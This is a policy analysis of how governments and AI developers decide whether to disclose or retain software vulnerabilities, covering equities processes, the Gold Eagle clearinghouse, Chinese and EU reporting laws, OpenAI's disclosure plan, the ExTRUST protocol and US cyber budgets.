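When the United States published its charter, RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017) warned that several countries were probably keeping and exploiting vulnerabilities without any process for weighing the consequences. Britain and Australia have since published their own processes.

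GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described its procedure in November 2018. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre consider a flaw first, and difficult cases go to an Equity Board. A senior official chairs the board, usually one from the Centre, which is GCHQ's defensive arm. The chair therefore usually represents defensive interests while working for the agency that wants to use the flaw. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises government surveillance, provides outside oversight.

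In 2019, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which also combines spying with cyber defense, published its principles for disclosing or keeping vulnerabilities. The agency makes the decisions itself and reports them every year to the defence minister and to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who can compel agency staff to produce documents and answer questions.

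| Country | Who decides | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A board of ten agencies, with the NSA as secretariat | Congressional committees, through classified reports |
| Britain | GCHQ, with its defensive arm usually in the chair | A senior judge |
| Australia | ASD | An inspector-general |

The American board represents the widest range of interests, since neither Britain nor Australia gives its finance or energy ministry a permanent vote. Oversight is stronger in Britain and Australia because their overseers can examine an agency's records directly. Neither overseer publishes details of individual flaws, so it is unknown whether this leads to more disclosure.

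All three countries also share intelligence with one another. GCHQ does not have to review a flaw that a partner country has already put through a similar process, and the American charter allows agreements with foreign partners to restrict disclosure. A flaw that one ally shares with another may therefore get only one review, by officials who give little weight to the other country's hospitals and companies.

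### Thousands of flaws and one board

The NSA tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Microsoft software in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026). The model's speed impressed unnamed officials, but they did not reveal which flaws it found or whether the agency already knew of them. It is unclear whether any part of the government has used the model to attack. The NSA was among the first 40 or so organizations with access, even though the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which largely barred government departments from using its models.

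If the board applied its usual questions, it should have disclosed most of whatever the test found. Microsoft had the same model and the source code of its own products, so it was likely to find many of the same flaws. Curry reports that at least one unauthorized group had also gained access to Mythos, which is another reason to doubt that the government would have had exclusive use of the flaws.

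The number of flaws is a harder problem. Microsoft fixed about 972 in its September 2026 update alone, according to SC Media's *It's More Secure When It's Disabled*. That is 25 times as many as the US government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. Nobody knows how many of the 972 AI found, or how many the NSA would have wanted, but a single agency with a good model could now plausibly submit thousands of flaws a year for review.

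If each of the ten bodies spent 15 minutes on each of 5,000 flaws, the paperwork would take a manageable 12,500 hours a year, the work of about seven full-time employees. Disputes would cause more trouble. If agencies disagreed about one flaw in twenty, the board would have 250 cases a year, or about 21 at each monthly meeting. At half an hour each, every meeting would last more than ten hours. Under that pressure, officials would probably start approving recommendations in batches, and most of the recommendations would come from the agencies that want to use the flaws.

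Agencies could also keep flaws out of the queue without breaking a rule. An agency has to submit a vulnerability only after determining that it is real and unknown. A model produces candidates, and someone still has to confirm each one. An agency with 10,000 candidates could confirm and submit only those it needs for an operation and leave the rest unconfirmed. The charter sets no deadline for checking a candidate, and it dates from a time when a person usually found a flaw and understood it on the same day.

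Reviewing flaws one at a time also hides their combined risk. Suppose an agency wants to keep 30 flaws in the same product, each with a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery within a year, RAND's median figure. Each may look safe enough to keep, but if the chances are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that someone finds at least one within a year. The intelligence benefit grows much more slowly, because the agency may need only two or three ways into the product. A limit on the number of retained flaws per product would address this directly, but the charter has none.

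The potential losses may be growing too. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects AI to bring back incidents that spread through widely shared flaws, like the SQL Slammer worm of January 2003. The investment bank where he worked responded to that worm by disconnecting from the internet for a week while it patched its systems. If he is right, a board that judges by experience from the 2010s, when attacks relied more on deception, will underestimate the harm from a flaw in common software.

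Disclosing everything at once is not a good answer either, because open-source maintainers are already behind on Anthropic's reports. By *Policy Pulse*'s totals, 18 percent of the reported flaws had been patched around the start of September. Two months later the share was 12 percent, although maintainers had had little time to fix many of the newer ones. A government that added thousands of its own reports would compete for the same maintainers' time. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a program the administration has started to coordinate such reports with industry, but the program does not decide which flaws the government may keep secret.

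### Proposals for reform and the replies to them

In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Daniel argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities demands a different process for retaining flaws for offensive operations, and their subtitle calls for moving beyond the VEP. Their position matters because both once reassured the public about the stockpile, Healey by estimating that it held dozens of flaws and Daniel as the official in charge. Both could have been right in 2016, because a process that suited a few dozen hard-won flaws may not suit an agency that can find thousands.

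Other critics have wanted changes since long before AI could find flaws in bulk. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, lists demands for shorter retention, more frequent reassessment, agreed standards and seats for the private sector. The case for more frequent reassessment is now the clearest because rivals' models are improving so quickly. Private seats are harder to arrange because a company's representative would learn about flaws in competitors' products, and each additional person who knows of a flaw could leak it.

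Schwartz and Knake also proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, so that an agency with a defensive mission would keep the records. A 2017 Senate bill, the PATCH Act, would have written the process into law with Homeland Security as chair, but Congress did not pass it. The NSA's defenders can reply that its staff understand the flaws and that Homeland Security would depend on their advice anyway. Moving the records would also not address flaws that an agency never submits for review.

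To address that problem, Gaudion proposes that the inspector general of the intelligence community audit the stockpile. She argues that critics have put too much faith in Congress and public reporting. The inspector general is a watchdog inside the executive branch whose staff can handle classified material, so the office could examine individual flaws, which the public cannot do. An auditor could also check whether each exploit an agency used in its operations has a matching record in the process. If the stockpile is still in the dozens, the auditor could check all of it. If it runs to thousands, a random sample would be enough. If agencies had failed to submit one flaw in twenty, a sample of 60 would include at least one of the missing flaws 95 percent of the time.

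Defenders of the present process give several reasons not to require more disclosure or scrutiny. In 2017 the White House argued that the government needed to keep a few capabilities for use against very skilled adversaries whose actions might otherwise go unnoticed. Such targets patch known flaws quickly, so a zero-day may be the only way in. AI may strengthen this argument. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could reduce the pool of usable flaws, which would make each remaining one more valuable to the agency holding it. But faster discovery would also make someone else more likely to find each flaw, so its higher value alone would not justify keeping it.

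Some former insiders think that the VEP already gives away too much. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, called the process "broken" in 2016. People who share their view stress that disclosure can damage operations that have already ended. A target that stored its network traffic can search it for signs that someone used a newly published flaw, learn of a break-in from years earlier, and perhaps work out who was responsible. The board can consider this under the charter, but this reason for secrecy lasts as long as anyone might hold old recordings, which could be indefinitely.

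Defenders can also point to actual disclosures. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which let an attacker make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. The agency won praise for reporting a flaw it could have exploited, but OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* used the occasion to criticize how the government makes these decisions. A single publicized report is weak evidence about how the government handles flaws the public never hears about, and an audit would provide much better evidence.

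An audit still depends on an auditor whom the president cannot easily remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, after Gaudion had published her proposal. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An inspector general can report what an audit finds but cannot order an agency to disclose a flaw.

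## Clearinghouses and reporting laws that decide who learns first

The VEP covers only flaws that American agencies find or buy. Other rules determine who first learns of flaws found by companies and independent researchers. Anyone who learns of a flaw before the public does can use that time to protect systems or break into them. The rules differ on who must report a flaw, to whom, how quickly, and whether the recipient may use it for attack.

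| Arrangement | Who reports | Who hears first | Deadline | Ban on offensive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, United States, 2026 | Anyone, voluntarily | A university-run center working with federal agencies | None | None in the executive order |
| Vulnerability regulation, China, 2021 | Makers of network products | The industry ministry | 48 hours | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act, European Union, from September 2026 | Makers of digital products, for flaws already under attack | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | None explicit |
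| OpenAI's plan, October 2026 | OpenAI and its partners, voluntarily | The software's maintainers | None fixed | None known |

None of these rules clearly bans offensive use, so the practical difference between them is how many unpatched flaws reach a government and how long those flaws stay useful.

### Executive Order 14409 and early access to models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. A clearinghouse collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks them and routes them to whoever can fix the flaws. The order also calls for this one to search for flaws itself,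 keep participants from scanning the same software twice, and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

Section 3 concerns the AI models that find flaws. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, uses a classified test to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

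Unit 42 found 14,090 vulnerabilities in two months with models that were already on sale, so an agency with a stronger model and plenty of computing power could plausibly find thousands in thirty days. But once the trusted partners have the same model, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, and the rediscovery rate for any the agency kept secret would jump. An agency that expects this should report most of what it finds. If it wants to use a few of the flaws, Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests doing so at once.

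The order does not forbid the government from using a model, or the flaws it finds, for attack. The closest wording makes early access subject to appropriate "use" requirements, along with confidentiality and intellectual property protections. A developer could negotiate terms that rule out offensive work, but the order does not require them, and outsiders might never see them. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the NSA's power to spy on foreign networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, describes the review window as time for agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive applications. It also notes that a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models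 broadly available to their staff.

The order does not mention the VEP either. Flaws that NSA analysts find with a borrowed model should still go through that review, but the review does not cover what the analysts learn about using the model to attack.

Section 3 also cannot be read to create a mandatory license for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review would miss important models if a major developer declined to take part. But it also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse.

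### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14. Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Reports enter through VINCE, an online platform for handling vulnerabilities run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software then uses AI to remove duplicates and to analyze and rank the reports. The institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has experience reporting flaws to the companies responsible, takes over the reports that seem to need coordination. Once a fix or workaround exists, Gold Eagle should get it quickly to federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

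Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At its launch, the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or described how it would protect sensitive data. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) adds that the announcement left open who would take part, how the program would choose software to test, and how long findings would stay among participants. The last question matters most for the balance between offense and defense, because the longer findings stay among participants, the longer the Defense Department knows of flaws that most users cannot guard against.

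Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. In a September 3 alert, Wiley advised participants to look for contractual protection in case Congress did not renew the law, which was due to expire at the end of that month.

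### Doubts about scale, funding and Treasury's lead

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, asked security experts about Gold Eagle a month after its launch, and most doubted that it could handle the volume of reports. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on disclosure, thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. Anthropic's models alone had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. If each took an analyst four hours to check, the work would occupy 84 people for a year. Automated sorting could greatly reduce that number, but someone would still have to contact the maintainers.

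Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to the software's maker, so Gold Eagle would see only a small fraction. He also thought its role in checking flaws was somewhat outdated, because companies had learned to separate real flaws from false ones. The evidence is mixed. Outside reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the Anthropic findings they examined, but curl's maintainers rejected more than half of theirs.

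Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on money that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

Critics also question why Treasury leads. It does so partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris replies that researchers and maintainers have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, but neither with Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost much of its staff and is still losing experienced people. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, planned to leave for a new job in November.

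The security objection is that the VINCE database would hold unpatched flaws from many products. Moussouris calls this "a juicy target for adversaries", since one break-in could replace attacks on more than a thousand separate projects. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern. If Gold Eagle had received every flaw that Anthropic reported to maintainers by November 2, it would have held nearly 4,500 unpatched ones. Anthropic and the maintainers would have kept their own copies, so the database would have added another holder, with the full set, to the existing risk. Deleting the technical details as soon as a maintainer has reproduced a flaw would reduce what a thief could take.

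Treasury's security record gives some reason for concern. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) describes a November break-in at the department's financial crimes office, as well as accusations that several Chinese state-backed groups breached Treasury in 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence about Gold Eagle, because its reports go to a university platform. Investigators also saw no sign that the November intruders had reached the office's main databases.

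Some of the critics have a stake in the matter. Lorenc's company runs Athena, one of several industry projects that coordinate vulnerabilities. Others include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. Even so, he supports a government role in telling operators which flaws matter and what to do about them. Moussouris sees value in a body that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends each fix to everyone affected, if it takes on only what it can handle. She also thought that coordinating scans of the government's own agencies was more realistic than coordinating the world's researchers.

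Moussouris urged Treasury to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the program had helped. The government does not appear to have published a count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received or helped to fix. The response to the most prominent AI-assisted discovery since August, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, offers an indirect test. OpenAI led that response and brought in the White House and CISA, so Gold Eagle may have helped behind the scenes, but public accounts don't describe any role for it.

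### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 1, 2021, China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The ministry passes the report to the national emergency response center and to a center run by the police. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws but do not require it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft, but not to an American clearinghouse.

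The ministry has enforced the rule broadly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The next month the ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba had not made the tool, so the ministry evidently expected companies to report important flaws they found in other developers' products as well as their own.

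There is evidence that China uses the reported flaws in attacks. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced the flow of reports and found that the emergency response center shares flaws with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, which also runs hacking operations. Microsoft noted in its 2022 Digital Defense Report that China-based groups had used more zero-days over the past year, and thought this likely reflected the rule's first full year. A researcher's work could reach the state quickly even before the rule. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Chinese intelligence had used an iPhone exploit against Uyghurs soon after it won a prize at a Chinese hacking contest in 2018, and before Apple fixed the flaw.

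The institutional evidence is the strongest of the three because it shows how the makers' reports can reach an agency that hacks. It doesn't prove that the agency exploited any particular flaw that came through the ministry. Microsoft's evidence shows only that the rise coincided with the rule, and better detection or a larger hacking force could also explain it. The iPhone case predates the rule.

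A reported flaw is useful for attacks only for a limited time, since the maker already knows about it and is presumably working on a patch. Even so, a steady flow of reports adds up to a stockpile. Suppose makers report 1,000 usable flaws a year and take 60 days to patch each one. The ministry learns of each flaw by the second day, which leaves 58 days before the patch, so at any moment it knows of about 160 unpatched flaws. If AI increased the reports tenfold without speeding up patching, it would know of about 1,600. Slower patching therefore gives such a state more flaws to attack with, even if it never buys an exploit.

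### Europe's duty to report flaws under attack

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. Since September 11, 2026, their makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold but can delay this in exceptional cases. A maker that breaks the reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

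More than 50 security experts objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain a running list of software with unpatched flaws, which would attract thieves and tempt intelligence services. They asked lawmakers to forbid governments to use the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to let makers wait to report a flaw until 72 hours after a fix was available. The final law includes neither provision, though it requires ENISA to protect the reporting platform.

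The objection is weaker against the European law than against the Chinese rule or a busy Gold Eagle, because makers must report a flaw only once someone is exploiting it. Google counted about 11 exploited zero-days a month in the first eight months of 2026. If makers took two weeks to fix each one, the European platform would hold about five unpatched flaws at a time. Google's count misses undetected attacks and unmonitored products, so the platform may hold several times more, but that would still be far fewer than the 160 in the Chinese example. The early reports also need only general information about the flaw, which would seldom be enough to build an exploit.

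The law also affects offense in a way its critics rarely discuss. A maker that discovers a foreign intelligence service has broken into a customer's system through its product must report the flaw within a day, and other countries' teams soon hear of it. Each use of a retained flaw against a European target is therefore more likely to end the flaw's usefulness, which raises the rate d in the retention formula and makes secrecy worth less.

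### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's disclosure plan

Companies whose models find flaws also decide who learns of them first. Anthropic follows the 90-day disclosure convention. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. OpenAI may still publish when that serves the public interest. This flexibility helps volunteer maintainers with long backlogs, but it removes the pressure that a deadline puts on software makers who would otherwise leave their users exposed.

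OpenAI tested its approach on PHP, an open-source language that runs nearly 70 percent of websites. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and the cloud security company Wiz independently found and reported that flaw and another one. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both flaws had existed for decades and would let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Wiz said that proving they were exploitable took a very complex chain of steps. That complexity may explain why nobody had reported the flaws earlier, and it would also have made them attractive to an intelligence agency. The agency could have classed them as flaws that "nobody but us" could use, until two teams found the same one before it became public.

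The response took two months. According to OpenAI's account, *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the fixes while Wiz, the internet services company Cloudflare and others prepared protections. When the patch came out on October 21, officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to install it or consider taking their sites offline. Sabin reports that 4chan and some of Wikipedia's services went down until staff patched them.

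The plan that OpenAI drew from this experience has five stages, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also run leading models against the fix to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organizations that protect many users get a head start. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
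3. The responders bring in governments. For the PHP flaws, OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, the National Cyber Director's office, a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, and authorities abroad.
4. Once the fix and the schedule are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

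Who gets early notice depends on how many others an organization protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret, though the maintainers make the final choice. OpenAI has asked the public how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and an example shows how to weigh its considerations together. Suppose a leak before the patch would cost $100 million, and each additional organization has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking. Telling one more organization then costs $500,000 on average, so it makes sense only if the head start prevents more damage than that. Notifying a large hosting company easily meets this standard, but notifying a single shop with its own website does not. With 60 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is 26 percent, which is a good reason to tell most of them late.

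Under the plan, governments learn of a flaw before its patch is public, and Zorz mentions no condition on what they may do with the details. Participants receive what their job requires, which can include working exploits. An agency could attack in the weeks before the patch's release, but it would risk alerting the target to a flaw that was about to become useless. The greater worry is that a few companies, rather than an accountable public body, choose which governments hear early. The plan gives no one outside the group, including Japan's officials, a right to be notified.

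### The shortage of people to fix flaws

Early notice protects people only if somebody writes a patch and somebody else installs it. OpenAI created its Patch the Planet program in June partly for this reason. Its launch announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), acknowledged that finding bugs does not by itself protect users. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned dozens of engineers to the program. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs and filed 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 projects. Many more findings were still in private disclosure. Even so, dozens of engineers proposed only about three fixes per project, and volunteers still had to review them.

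Volunteer maintainers may need tested patches as well as help checking reports. For example, a project might receive 20 reports a week, half of them real. If checking a report takes two hours and fixing a real flaw takes six, the work comes to 100 hours a week. A clearinghouse that checked every report and passed on only the real ones would cut the load to 60 hours, still twice what volunteers with 30 hours between them could manage. If each real flaw also arrived with a tested patch that took two hours to review, the load would fall to 20 hours, and the volunteers could keep up.

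Executive Order 14409 does little about this. It directs the White House budget office to look for grants that could support applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities, but does not mention grants for repairing them. It also expands a hiring program for federal cybersecurity specialists, who might help agencies install patches but would not normally fix open-source code.

Operators are also slow to install patches. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from a report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026. An operator that installs patches once a month installs only about 23 percent of them within a week. The 71 percent applies only to flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority, so an operator that can identify those few and patch them within days removes most of the danger.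 CISA has told federal civilian agencies to prioritize patches in roughly this way. Gold Eagle could do the same for hospitals and water companies, using what the government knows about attackers' current targets.

OpenAI has raised the more drastic possibility that governments or operators might use a vulnerability to get into and patch machines they own but can no longer log in to. It also envisions permanent scanning of the whole internet that would alert site owners or repair their systems automatically. Offensive skill would then directly serve defense, but a faulty automatic patch could shut down many systems at once, and a state able to enter every vulnerable machine would need strict limits on what else it did there.

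### A United Nations norm without enforcement

Each of these arrangements covers one country, bloc or company. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under one norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to follow the group's report.

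The norm has had little visible effect on stockpiles. It sets no deadline, has no inspectors, and does not clearly require a state to report the flaws that its own agencies find. China could argue that its 48-hour rule complies because it promotes reporting, and the United States could say the same of the VEP. Stricter rules would face a practical obstacle, because a state cannot prove that it has disclosed a fair share of its flaws without revealing the ones it kept.

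### Comparing secret stockpiles with ExTRUST

Some cryptographic methods can get around part of that obstacle. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that lets states find out which of their secret flaws another state also holds, without showing one another their lists. The paper argues that a flaw in two stockpiles is worth less to both owners, since either side can patch its own systems against it or reveal it. Both owners should therefore be more willing to disclose the flaw, which would protect everyone's users.

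The states first need to describe flaws in the same way, so that two analysts who find the same flaw write the same text. ExTRUST combines the name of the affected product and the type of weakness, both from standard catalogs, with the name of the faulty function in the code. A hash function then turns each description into a fixed-length string that looks random, and identical descriptions give identical strings.

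In a simpler version, the states would publish their strings in a shared record and look for duplicates. Reinhold and colleagues built one on a blockchain, a record that no single member can alter, and found it insecure because anyone with a copy could guess descriptions, hash them and look for matches. A program with 50,000 functions and 1,000 possible types of weakness has only 50 million combinations, which would take 50 seconds to try at a million guesses a second. The state that recorded the flaw would not be able to detect the search.

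Their preferred version uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private data without revealing the data. Three colleagues can learn their total pay in a similar way. Each splits their own salary into three random parts, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Everyone then announces the sum of the parts they hold, and the three sums add up to the total. ExTRUST applies the same principle to comparisons:

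1. The states work out the length of the longest list. The others fill theirs up to that length with random dummy entries, which hides how many flaws each state has.
2. Each state sorts its list and attaches two secret random keys to every entry, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
3. The states jointly run the calculation, and none of them sees another's entries. For each entry, the result is the "match" key if at least one other state has the same entry, and the other key if not.
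4. All states see the resulting keys, but only the state that supplied a key knows which flaw it belongs to and what it means.
5. Each state decides whether to disclose its matching flaws.

If state A holds flaws 1, 2 and 3 and state B holds 3 and 4, each learns that the other has flaw 3 and nothing else about the other's list. With three or more states, a state learns that another state shares its flaw, but not which one. The method protects an honest state even if all the others cheat during the calculation. A faster approach using secure computer chips was rejected because every state would have had to trust the country that made the chips.

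The calculation is slow but practical for something that runs daily or weekly. In tests with circuits of realistic size, Reinhold and colleagues estimated these running times:

| Flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 500 | 4 minutes | 31 minutes | 134 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 49 minutes | 210 minutes |

The descriptions of flaws are a weaker point than the cryptography. Two analysts may classify the same flaw differently or trace it to different functions, and then the system misses the match. Reinhold and colleagues accept such misses because a false match could lead a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. More detailed descriptions would make false matches rarer but misses more common. Nobody has yet tested how often independent experts produce the same description.

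Guessing is harder than with the blockchain, but still possible. A dishonest state can no longer test guesses alone, because every comparison needs the other states to take part. At 1,000 guesses a week, trying all 50 million combinations would take almost a thousand years. But a state that suspects one type of weakness in a component with 1,000 functions could test them all in a single run. A dishonest state could also enter a flaw it had only guessed at, to make a rival believe that the flaw was no longer exclusive and give it up.

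The system cannot make a state enter its best exploits, and it does not require anyone to disclose a match. A match may even encourage an attack, because each state then knows that the other could report the flaw at any time and has a reason to use its exploit while it still works. An agreement to disclose every match within a few days would reduce the temptation, but a state willing to break the agreement could still attack in the first hours.

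A comparison would probably retire few flaws. Earlier estimates of rediscovery suggest a 5.7 to 20 percent chance that any flaw one state holds is also held by the other. If each state held 50 flaws, they would find about 3 to 10 matches. States that find flaws on demand with AI would have shorter lists and fewer matches, and each would keep the model that could replace the flaws it gave up.

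## What public budgets show about offense and defense

An administration requests money, the legislature approves some or all of it, and agencies spend it, sometimes years later. Nearly all the public American figures for cyber operations are requests, although press reports often present them as settled budgets. The figures are for federal fiscal years (FY), which start in October, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026.

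### The Pentagon's cyber request

The largest public total covers the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) contains a request for $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", including $12.1 billion for cybersecurity. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gives the other parts and compares the total with about $15.1 billion in the FY2026 budget. That earlier figure was also a request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) divides it into the same categories, which allows a comparison line by line. Every figure in this table is a request:

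| Pentagon cyber request | FY2026 | FY2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
| – Cyber Command's part of operations | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion | +58% |
| Research and development | $612 million | $633 million | +3% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

The Pentagon wants to spend 57 percent more on cybersecurity than on operations. Even if all the money for operations and research paid for attacks, offense would receive about 41 percent of the total, less than defense.

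Operations spending would grow faster than cybersecurity spending, but the gap is small. Operations would rise from 36 to 38 percent of the total, and cybersecurity would still gain more dollars ($3.0 billion against $2.3 billion). If both lines kept growing at these rates, which budgets rarely do for long, operations would overtake cybersecurity in the seventh year.

The cybersecurity money mainly protects the Pentagon's own networks, weapons and suppliers. It pays for new encryption equipment, security checks on defense contractors, and a move to "zero trust", a design that assumes intruders are already inside the network. Hospitals and water companies would benefit only indirectly.

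### The 2025 law and Cyber Command's AI program

Other relevant sums are outside the regular request or too small to show up in its totals. Some come from *H. R. 1* (2025), a large tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. The figures for Cyber Command's AI program come from Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*, and those for civilian agencies from The Cipher Brief's *America’s Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) and GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

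| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations, 2025 law | $1 billion | Enacted |
| Cyber Command's AI work, 2025 law | $250 million | Enacted |
| Military encryption upgrades, 2025 law | $1.685 billion | Enacted |
| DARPA's defensive cybersecurity programs, 2025 law | $20 million | Enacted |
| Cyber Command's AI program, FY2026 | $5 million | Requested |
| Cyber Command's AI program, FY2027 | $138 million | Requested |
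| CISA, FY2027 | Just over $2 billion, a cut of $707 million | Requested |
| Cybersecurity at all civilian agencies, FY2027 | $12.2 billion | Requested |

No row shows money that an agency has already spent, because these documents do not report it.

Washington Technology's *DOD gets millions for cyber capabilities under GOP reconciliation package* (2025) and Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* both misreported the first figure, the funding for offensive cyber capabilities, as $1 million. Section 20009 of the law provides $1 billion. The two outlets have the same publisher and ran closely related stories, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

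The law provides more money for defense than for offense when its encryption upgrades are counted as defensive, which they are. Together with DARPA's $20 million, they bring defense to $1.7 billion. Offense receives $1 billion, or $1.25 billion if all of Cyber Command's $250 million for AI counts as offense. The law appears to favor offense by 50 to 1 only if the $1 billion is compared with DARPA's $20 million alone.

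The $1 billion also covers several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) explains that the Pentagon can commit the money until September 2029 and pay the bills through FY2034. Spread evenly until the 2029 deadline, it comes to about $235 million a year, or 4 percent of the FY2026 request for operations. Adding this money to the request could count some of it twice, because the Pentagon's FY2026 documents also included its plan for allocating the new law's funds.

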